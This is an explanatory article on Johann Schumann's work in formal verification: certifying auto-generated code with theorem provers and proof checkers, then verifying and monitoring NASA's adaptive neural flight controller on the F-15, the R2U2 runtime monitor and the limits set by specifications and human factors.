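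The team left out two obligations that were false, and E-SETHEO solved all 1,987 remaining fully simplified tasks. A version of E-SETHEO without one of its components, the prover E, also solved them all, using only about ten minutes of computing time in total. The newest version of Vampire did worse than its predecessor, which fits Schumann's complaint that progress on the usual test problems doesn't necessarily help with software.

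The provers failed at some tasks that look trivial to a person. For example, if a program changes two diagonal entries of a symmetric 2×2 matrix, the matrix stays symmetric, because symmetry only constrains the entries off the diagonal. E-SETHEO couldn't prove this. SPASS could, but it failed with a 3×3 matrix or a third change, and the generated programs contained 6×6 matrices with 36 changes. For each change, a prover has to consider whether an entry has the new value or the old one, and these cases multiply.

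The simplifier needed special rules for such situations, and some of these rules almost amounted to doing the proof. On the vector norm policy, the general rules eliminated many easy tasks, but no prover solved more than about 60% of the remaining ones. After the team added rules designed for that policy, six of the seven provers solved every task. This is good evidence that a carefully tuned system can certify the output of its own generators, but four programs are too few to show how much extra tuning a new algorithm or policy would need.

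Removing irrelevant axioms helped less than Schumann's earlier work would suggest. When the team dropped seven of the 44 fixed axioms for the three policies that didn't need them, E found some new proofs but lost others. But seven is a small cut compared with the hundreds of axioms that Schellhorn and Reif had removed.

The fourth stage was the least mature. Almost none of the fast provers had a dedicated proof checker, so the team used Ivy, which combines OTTER with a checker that its developers had formally verified. On the fully simplified tasks, Ivy's success rate was 100% for array bounds, 89.2% for initialisation and 65% for sensor use. *Practical Proof Checking* describes a semantic method, in which another prover confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. This method confirmed 129 of 131 proofs found by SPASS and a version of E, most of them in under 30 seconds. Its results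 are weaker evidence than Ivy's unless the confirming prover is itself verified.

### Trusted and untrusted parts

Only an error in a trusted part of the system can make an unsafe program appear safe, because trusted parts check the results of the untrusted ones. The generator and the prover, by far the largest parts, are both untrusted.

Schumann used factoring to explain the idea to Muehlhauser. A program that finds the prime factors of large numbers is complicated and hard to verify, but anyone can check its answers by multiplication. If it gives 89 × 97 as the factors of 8,633, a single multiplication confirms the answer. A program that does this check is short enough to verify and fast enough to run on every answer. Similarly, finding a proof may require a huge search, while checking one only requires going through its steps. If the prover makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof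 and the generated program doesn't get a certificate.

The verification condition generator has to be trusted, so the team kept it simple enough for a person to confirm by reading that it was correct, and left all simplification to a separate program. A prover can check each simplification rule separately. If a rule replaces formula T with formula S, the prover has to show that S implies T, so that any proof of S also establishes T.

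No checker can correct for errors in the safety policy or the domain theory, the axioms about subjects such as arithmetic and matrices. The faulty loop would pass if the policy gave n as the highest permitted index, or if the domain theory contained the false axiom that i ≤ n implies i ≤ n − 1. In either case the proof would be logically valid, and the checker would correctly accept it. Contradictory axioms would be worse, since any statement can be proved from them.

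Newer systems have the same limitation. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof for the messaging protocol Signal, but the proof still depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and rules describing the processor.

In 2014 Schumann said that current technology could not formally verify whole synthesis systems or theorem provers, which ran to tens of thousands of lines. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test entry points exit without a crash, memory-safety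 error or failed assertion on inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment. Size is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2014, but a theorem prover can run without crashing and still produce a false proof, so doing without the checker would require proving a stronger property.

### Specifications and evidence

Schumann considered the safety policy and the domain theory the practical bottleneck of the system. In his experience, a formula longer than five lines very probably contains a bug, and he told Muehlhauser that there was no easy way around this. He also estimated that specifications have at least as many bugs as code. Both judgements rest on his decades of work with such formulas, and he offered no counts to support them.

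The two false obligations in the prover experiment came from the sensor-use policy, one in each AutoFilter program. Both arose because the original specification, which the generator had followed, didn't use every element of the filter's initial state.

Schumann thought formal methods were most useful for ruling out well-understood faults, such as division by zero or reading a variable that has no value yet. Even then, he expected a proof to reduce testing, not replace it, and he also wanted the software monitored during operation.

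Muehlhauser also asked how much safer formal methods make a system, and whether anyone had tested this. Schumann's intuition was that they could increase safety substantially, but he knew of no empirical test and thought an unbiased one would be very hard to run. A fair comparison might need equally skilled teams to build the same system with and without formal methods, then use both versions long enough for rare failures to appear. Schumann named successful applications, including the automated train control on Line 14 of the Paris Metro and Airbus's work on safety-critical aircraft software. These examples show that companies can use formal methods on large systems, but without comparable systems built the ordinary way, they don't show how much safety the methods added.

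## Checking flight software that learns, before and during flight

The certificates for AutoBayes and AutoFilter code apply to programs that don't change after they are checked. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation, so it may later fly the aircraft with different parameters from the ones engineers tested. Schumann worked on this problem at Ames in the 2000s, mostly using one research aircraft as his example.

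### A neural network for a damaged F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used a heavily modified F-15 at the Dryden Flight Research Center in California. The aircraft had extra control surfaces, called canards, in front of its wings. Engineers could move the canards to imitate wing damage during a flight.

In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann describe how the controller combines the pilot's stick movements with the airspeed, altitude and angle of attack to determine how the aircraft should move. It then uses a mathematical model of the aircraft in reverse to find the control surface movements that would produce this motion. If a surface jams or breaks, the model no longer fits the aircraft, which then doesn't respond as the pilot intended. A neural network therefore adds a correction, and it trains itself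 during the flight to reduce the difference between the desired and the actual motion.

The network multiplies its inputs together in various combinations, gives each product a weight and adds up the results:

correction = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ

The Bs are the products, such as a sensor reading times a control command, and the ws are the weights. Learning changes only the weights. In the version that Larson, Burken and colleagues describe in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, one setting determines how fast the weights change, and an additional term limits their growth.

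### Convergence, speed and stability

Aviation authorities expect certified software to behave in service as it did in testing. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2005), Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues pointed out that a learning program can meet this expectation in a narrow sense, since it always behaves the same way given the same inputs and starting values. They thought the real difficulty was to show that the program learns the right values, learns them fast enough and remains stable while learning.

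Nearly all the algorithms they considered have the same basic update rule. The new value of a parameter is the old value plus a correction, which is the latest error multiplied by a number called the learning gain. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification*, a set of slides on the same work, writes the rule for a controller that is learning how much control movement goes with a given change in the aircraft's motion:

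Tₖ₊₁ ≈ Tₖ + K(Δuₖ − TₖΔyₖ)

Here Δu is the change in control, Δy is the measured change in motion, T is the current estimate of the relation between them, and K is the learning gain. The bracketed term is the error.

In an invented example with one parameter, suppose the correct value of T is 2, the first estimate is 1, and Δy is always 1. With a gain of 0.5, the next three estimates are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which steadily approach 2. With a gain of 0.1, they are 1.1, 1.19 and about 1.27, and this progress may be too slow for a pilot in trouble. With a gain of 2.5, they are 3.5, −0.25 and 5.375, so each correction overshoots by more than the last.

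Jacklin and colleagues say that a system flying an aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn something useful. No general method can guarantee that an algorithm will finish within a given time without assumptions about the starting values and the aircraft's behaviour. Raising the gain usually speeds up learning but makes instability more likely, and an unstable network can send wildly varying commands to the control surfaces.

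Engineers can sometimes prove stability with a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They define a quantity that behaves like the system's energy and show that it never increases. Such a proof can establish that the errors stay within some limit, but it doesn't establish how large that limit is or how long the system takes to get there, and both matter a great deal to a pilot.

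Learning can also converge to the wrong answer. The 2005 paper illustrates this with a curve of the error for each value of one parameter, which has a shallow valley and a deeper one. An algorithm that always moves downhill will settle at the bottom of the shallow valley, a local minimum, if it starts near there, but will find the best value if it starts on the far side of the deeper valley. Starting from the same point every time would make the result repeatable, but a pilot may switch on the learning system in the middle of a flight, or the computer may have to restart. Real controllers have dozens of parameters, often more than they need to describe the aircraft, and therefore many local minima.

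Good control can interfere with learning. Once the aircraft responds well, the controller rarely needs to change its commands, and the remaining variation in the measurements is mostly sensor noise, which the algorithm may start to learn from. Engineers can then stop the learning or add small deliberate disturbances to the commands, but Jacklin and colleagues considered both remedies very hard to verify mathematically.

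They advised using learning only where nobody can predict the system's behaviour in advance, as with a damaged aircraft or a robot that picks up loads of unknown mass. For conditions that engineers can foresee, they recommended considering an older technique called gain scheduling. Engineers calculate suitable controller settings for a number of speeds and altitudes before the flight, and the computer selects from these settings or interpolates between them. Gain scheduling works less well in conditions that nobody planned for, but it avoids many of the problems of learning.

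### An error band around the network's output

Gupta and Schumann built the "confidence tool" to estimate, while the network is learning, how far its output may be from the correct value. The tool calculates a band around the output that should contain the correct value with 95% probability. A narrow band means the network has probably adapted, and a wide one means it is still learning or can't adapt.

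The tool treats the weights as uncertain quantities and uses the training data to work out which values are plausible. In the standard formula for this approach, from Christopher Bishop's 1995 textbook on neural networks, the variance of the output is

σ² = 1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g

The first term, 1/β, is the variance of the noise in the data. The vector g lists how much the output changes for a small change in each weight, and the matrix A measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. For the F-15 network, g is the list of products B₁ to Bₙ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% band extends 1.96σ above and below the output.

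In an invented example, a network has one weight, the noise variance is 0.01 and A starts at 1. Every reading with B = 1 adds 100 to A. Before any readings, σ² is 0.01 + 1, so the band is about ±1.97. After ten readings, A is 1,001 and the band has narrowed to about ±0.21. If a failure now pushes B up to 10, far outside the range of the earlier readings, the band widens to ±0.65. Readings from before a failure also no longer describe how the aircraft behaves, so a tool used in flight has to reduce the influence of old data.

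Gupta and Schumann tested the tool in three simulations of the F-15. In each one, the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. With an undamaged aircraft, the network made small corrections, and the band widened slightly before it narrowed again. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at the moment of the command, at a different angle each time, and both the corrections and the band were much larger. In one of these runs, the aircraft was close to losing stability, and the network's output swung up and down inside a very wide band.

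Gupta, Guenther and colleagues repeated the exercise on Dryden's F-15 simulator, with a canard failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The band was narrow before the failure, widened substantially after it, and narrowed greatly as the network responded to further pilot commands. They also used a separate computer model to test whether the network helped. The network clearly reduced the jolt after some canard failures and made almost no difference after others.

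These runs show that the band changes in the right direction, but neither paper reports how often the correct value was inside it, which would directly test a 95% band. Jacklin and colleagues also point out a more basic weakness, which is that the tool can't tell a local minimum from the best solution. A network with mediocre weights can therefore have a reassuringly narrow band.

Jacklin lists the tool as tested on Dryden's F-15 system with a failure of the left stabilator, part of the tail, but doesn't say whether the test was in flight. *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, describes sending the information to whatever plans the flight, which on the F-15 was the pilot. Schumann and Yan Liu described a related measure for a second type of network in a conference volume edited by Wang, Yi and colleagues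 (2006). In 2010 the two edited a book on neural networks in high-assurance systems. Its opening survey, by Schumann, Gupta and Liu, covers cars, power systems and medical devices as well as aviation, and reviews the available methods of verification and validation.

### How Dryden made the flights safe

Dryden flew the network. Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, report that the project tried to prove stability with Lyapunov's method but that the result was "not conclusive". Larson and colleagues, however, write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees limits on the errors and the weights. Both can be true, because a proof about the controller's equations may be valid and still not give engineers the numbers they need to clear a particular aircraft for flight.

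Safety came mainly from restricting what the network could do. It ran on a single extra computer, which the engineers assumed could send a false full-scale command at any time. Conventional control laws ran on four redundant computers, which could disconnect the network and take over. The pilots accepted a jolt of at most 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways during the switch.

The first safety monitor failed to meet that limit. In simulation, it disconnected the network at 6 g after a false nose-up command, but the aircraft's momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g. The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which lets the network change its command freely within a small moving window. At the edge of the window, the command can change only slowly, and if it stays there too long, the flight computers disconnect the network. With this limiter, the same fault produced about 2.3 g. Another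 monitor estimated the loads at 40 points on the structure.

The floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times, but the count alone doesn't show how many of the commands were dangerous and how many were useful corrections that happened to be large. The limiter is much simpler than the confidence tool and needs no theory of learning. However, it only keeps the network's commands within bounds and gives the pilot no information about whether the network has learned anything.

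### R2U2

Schumann's later work extended monitoring from a network's output to the whole aircraft. From 2008 he led a project on software health management, which applies to software the kind of diagnosis that engineers already used for worn bearings and failed sensors. R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit), which he developed with Kristin Rozier, Thomas Reinbacher and others, combines software health management with runtime monitoring.

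R2U2 can run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. It reads the messages that sensors and flight computers exchange, without changing them. Because it runs on separate hardware, it takes no computing time from the flight software, and nobody has to add instructions to a program that the authorities have already approved.

Engineers write the properties in temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always" and "within 40 seconds" to ordinary logic. One example is that the aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command:

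always (takeoff command ⇒ within 0 to 40 seconds, altitude ≥ 600 feet)

R2U2 turns each property into observers, which are small monitoring circuits or programs. Suppose the command arrives 10 seconds into the mission, so the deadline is at 50 seconds. One type of observer gives a result immediately, which is useful for decisions that can't wait. At 10 seconds its result is "maybe", because the aircraft is still on the ground. Another type waits until the result is certain. If the aircraft reaches 600 feet at 43 seconds, the observer reports that the property holds for this command. If the aircraft is still at 580 feet at 50 seconds, the observer reports a violation.

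A violation can have several possible causes. The engine may be weak, the aircraft may be too heavy, or the altimeter may be stuck at 580 feet while the aircraft climbs normally. R2U2 therefore passes the results to a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of each fault. The developers convert the network beforehand into a fixed series of additions and multiplications so that it runs fast enough for use in flight.

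An invented example shows why more than one piece of evidence is needed. Suppose an altimeter is faulty on 1% of flights, and an alarm goes off on 95% of flights with the fault and 2% without it. Among 10,000 flights, 100 have the fault and 95 of these produce an alarm. The other 9,900 produce 198 false alarms. The probability of a fault after an alarm is 95/(95 + 198), or about 32%. If there is a second, independent alarm with the same rates, both alarms go off on about 90 flights with the fault and 4 without it, so the probability of a fault after both alarms rises to about 96%. But if both alarms depend on the same faulty cable, they aren't independent, and the second adds much less evidence.

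In *Temporal-Logic Based Runtime Observer Pairs for System Health Management of Real-Time Systems* (2014), Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann tested R2U2 on data recorded during a flight of NASA's unmanned Swift aircraft. Observers checked whether the laser altimeter, the barometric altimeter and the motion sensors agreed about climbing and descending, and a Bayesian network used the results to estimate the sensors' health. At one point the laser altimeter indicated a descent while the others indicated a climb. The estimated probability that the laser altimeter was healthy dropped sharply, which matched the test engineers' conclusion after the flight. The result is more convincing than one from a staged fault because the failure was real, but a single known failure can't show how often R2U2 would miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

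*From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later project in which Rozier and four co-authors used R2U2 to monitor an automated traffic management system for drones. The paper also points out that runtime monitoring of any kind detects violations but can't by itself make a system behave correctly. Someone still has to decide what the aircraft should do after an alarm.

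### Models, simulations and requirements

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, raises a related problem even though it doesn't learn in flight. Its developers build a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, and a computer uses the model to calculate a large table of advice for pilots. Only the table goes on board. Giannakopoulou, Guck and Schumann (2016), in *Exploring Model Quality for ACAS X*, objected that the usual certification process therefore never examines the model. They proposed measures of how well such a model matches the real world and applied them to ACAS X.

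With Yuning He, Schumann developed SysAI, a set of statistical methods for exploring how a complex or adaptive system behaves. Testing every combination of ten parameters with five values each would take almost ten million simulations. SysAI instead fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next runs, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This makes much better use of a limited number of runs, but it can still miss a small unsafe region far from any tested point.

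All these methods need a statement of what the system should do, which is hard to write for a learned component. An engineer can specify that a climb must take at most 40 seconds, but can't easily define in logic what makes an image a picture of a runway sign. Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann (2023) examined this problem in *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns*, a short preview of research that builds on FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements.

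The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers components that finish learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year treats systems that keep learning in operation as a separate problem. The network on the F-15 was one of these systems, which are the harder group.

### Proof, testing, monitoring and people

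Schumann wanted engineers to combine proof and testing with monitoring. He told Muehlhauser in 2014 that testing is always finite, so monitoring has to deal with what testing missed, including dormant bugs and unexpected environments.

The F-15 project fits this argument fairly well, since the attempted proof was inconclusive, simulator tests exposed a bad safety monitor, and the replacement worked in flight. But the 2005 paper, on which Schumann was second author, cautions that nobody knows how much more confidence several tools provide than one. For example, two methods that depend on the same faulty specification can both approve the same mistake.

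Muehlhauser also asked whether formal methods could eventually handle more complex properties, such as collision avoidance. Schumann thought the methods were already strong enough to specify and verify complex systems. But he called accurately predicting human behaviour, where a person has full or partial control, "still a big unsolved issue".

His example was the collision over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, which killed 71 people. Both aircraft had TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, and researchers had studied that system in detail with formal methods. But one crew received contradictory instructions from TCAS and the air traffic controller, and the Swiss control centre was understaffed. Schumann counted the pilots, the airline and the controllers as parts of the system, and a proof about the software alone does not cover them.

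He thought a fully automated aircraft might have handled the situation safely, but he didn't consider automation a complete answer. Passengers might refuse to board, and automated vehicles would have to share roads and airspace with people who make mistakes. Attackers could also exploit systems meant to improve safety. His example was ADS-B, the unencrypted system that aircraft use to broadcast their positions.

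Schumann used the 2010 engine explosion on a Qantas A380 to illustrate another problem, how to give operators a short and correct account of a complex system's condition. The pilots received about 400 diagnostic and error messages, some of which contradicted each other or recommended dangerous actions. Luckily, they had time to work through them. More monitoring can make this problem worse if every monitor adds another message, which is a good reason to combine the results into a diagnosis, as R2U2 does.

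Muehlhauser had also mentioned rules like those Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots, such as never harming a human being. Schumann answered that engineers would have to solve a number of problems before they could come close to discussing "global properties like the laws of robotics". He named practical problems, such as how a car's driving assistant should respond to a driver's mistake without frightening the driver into making another.
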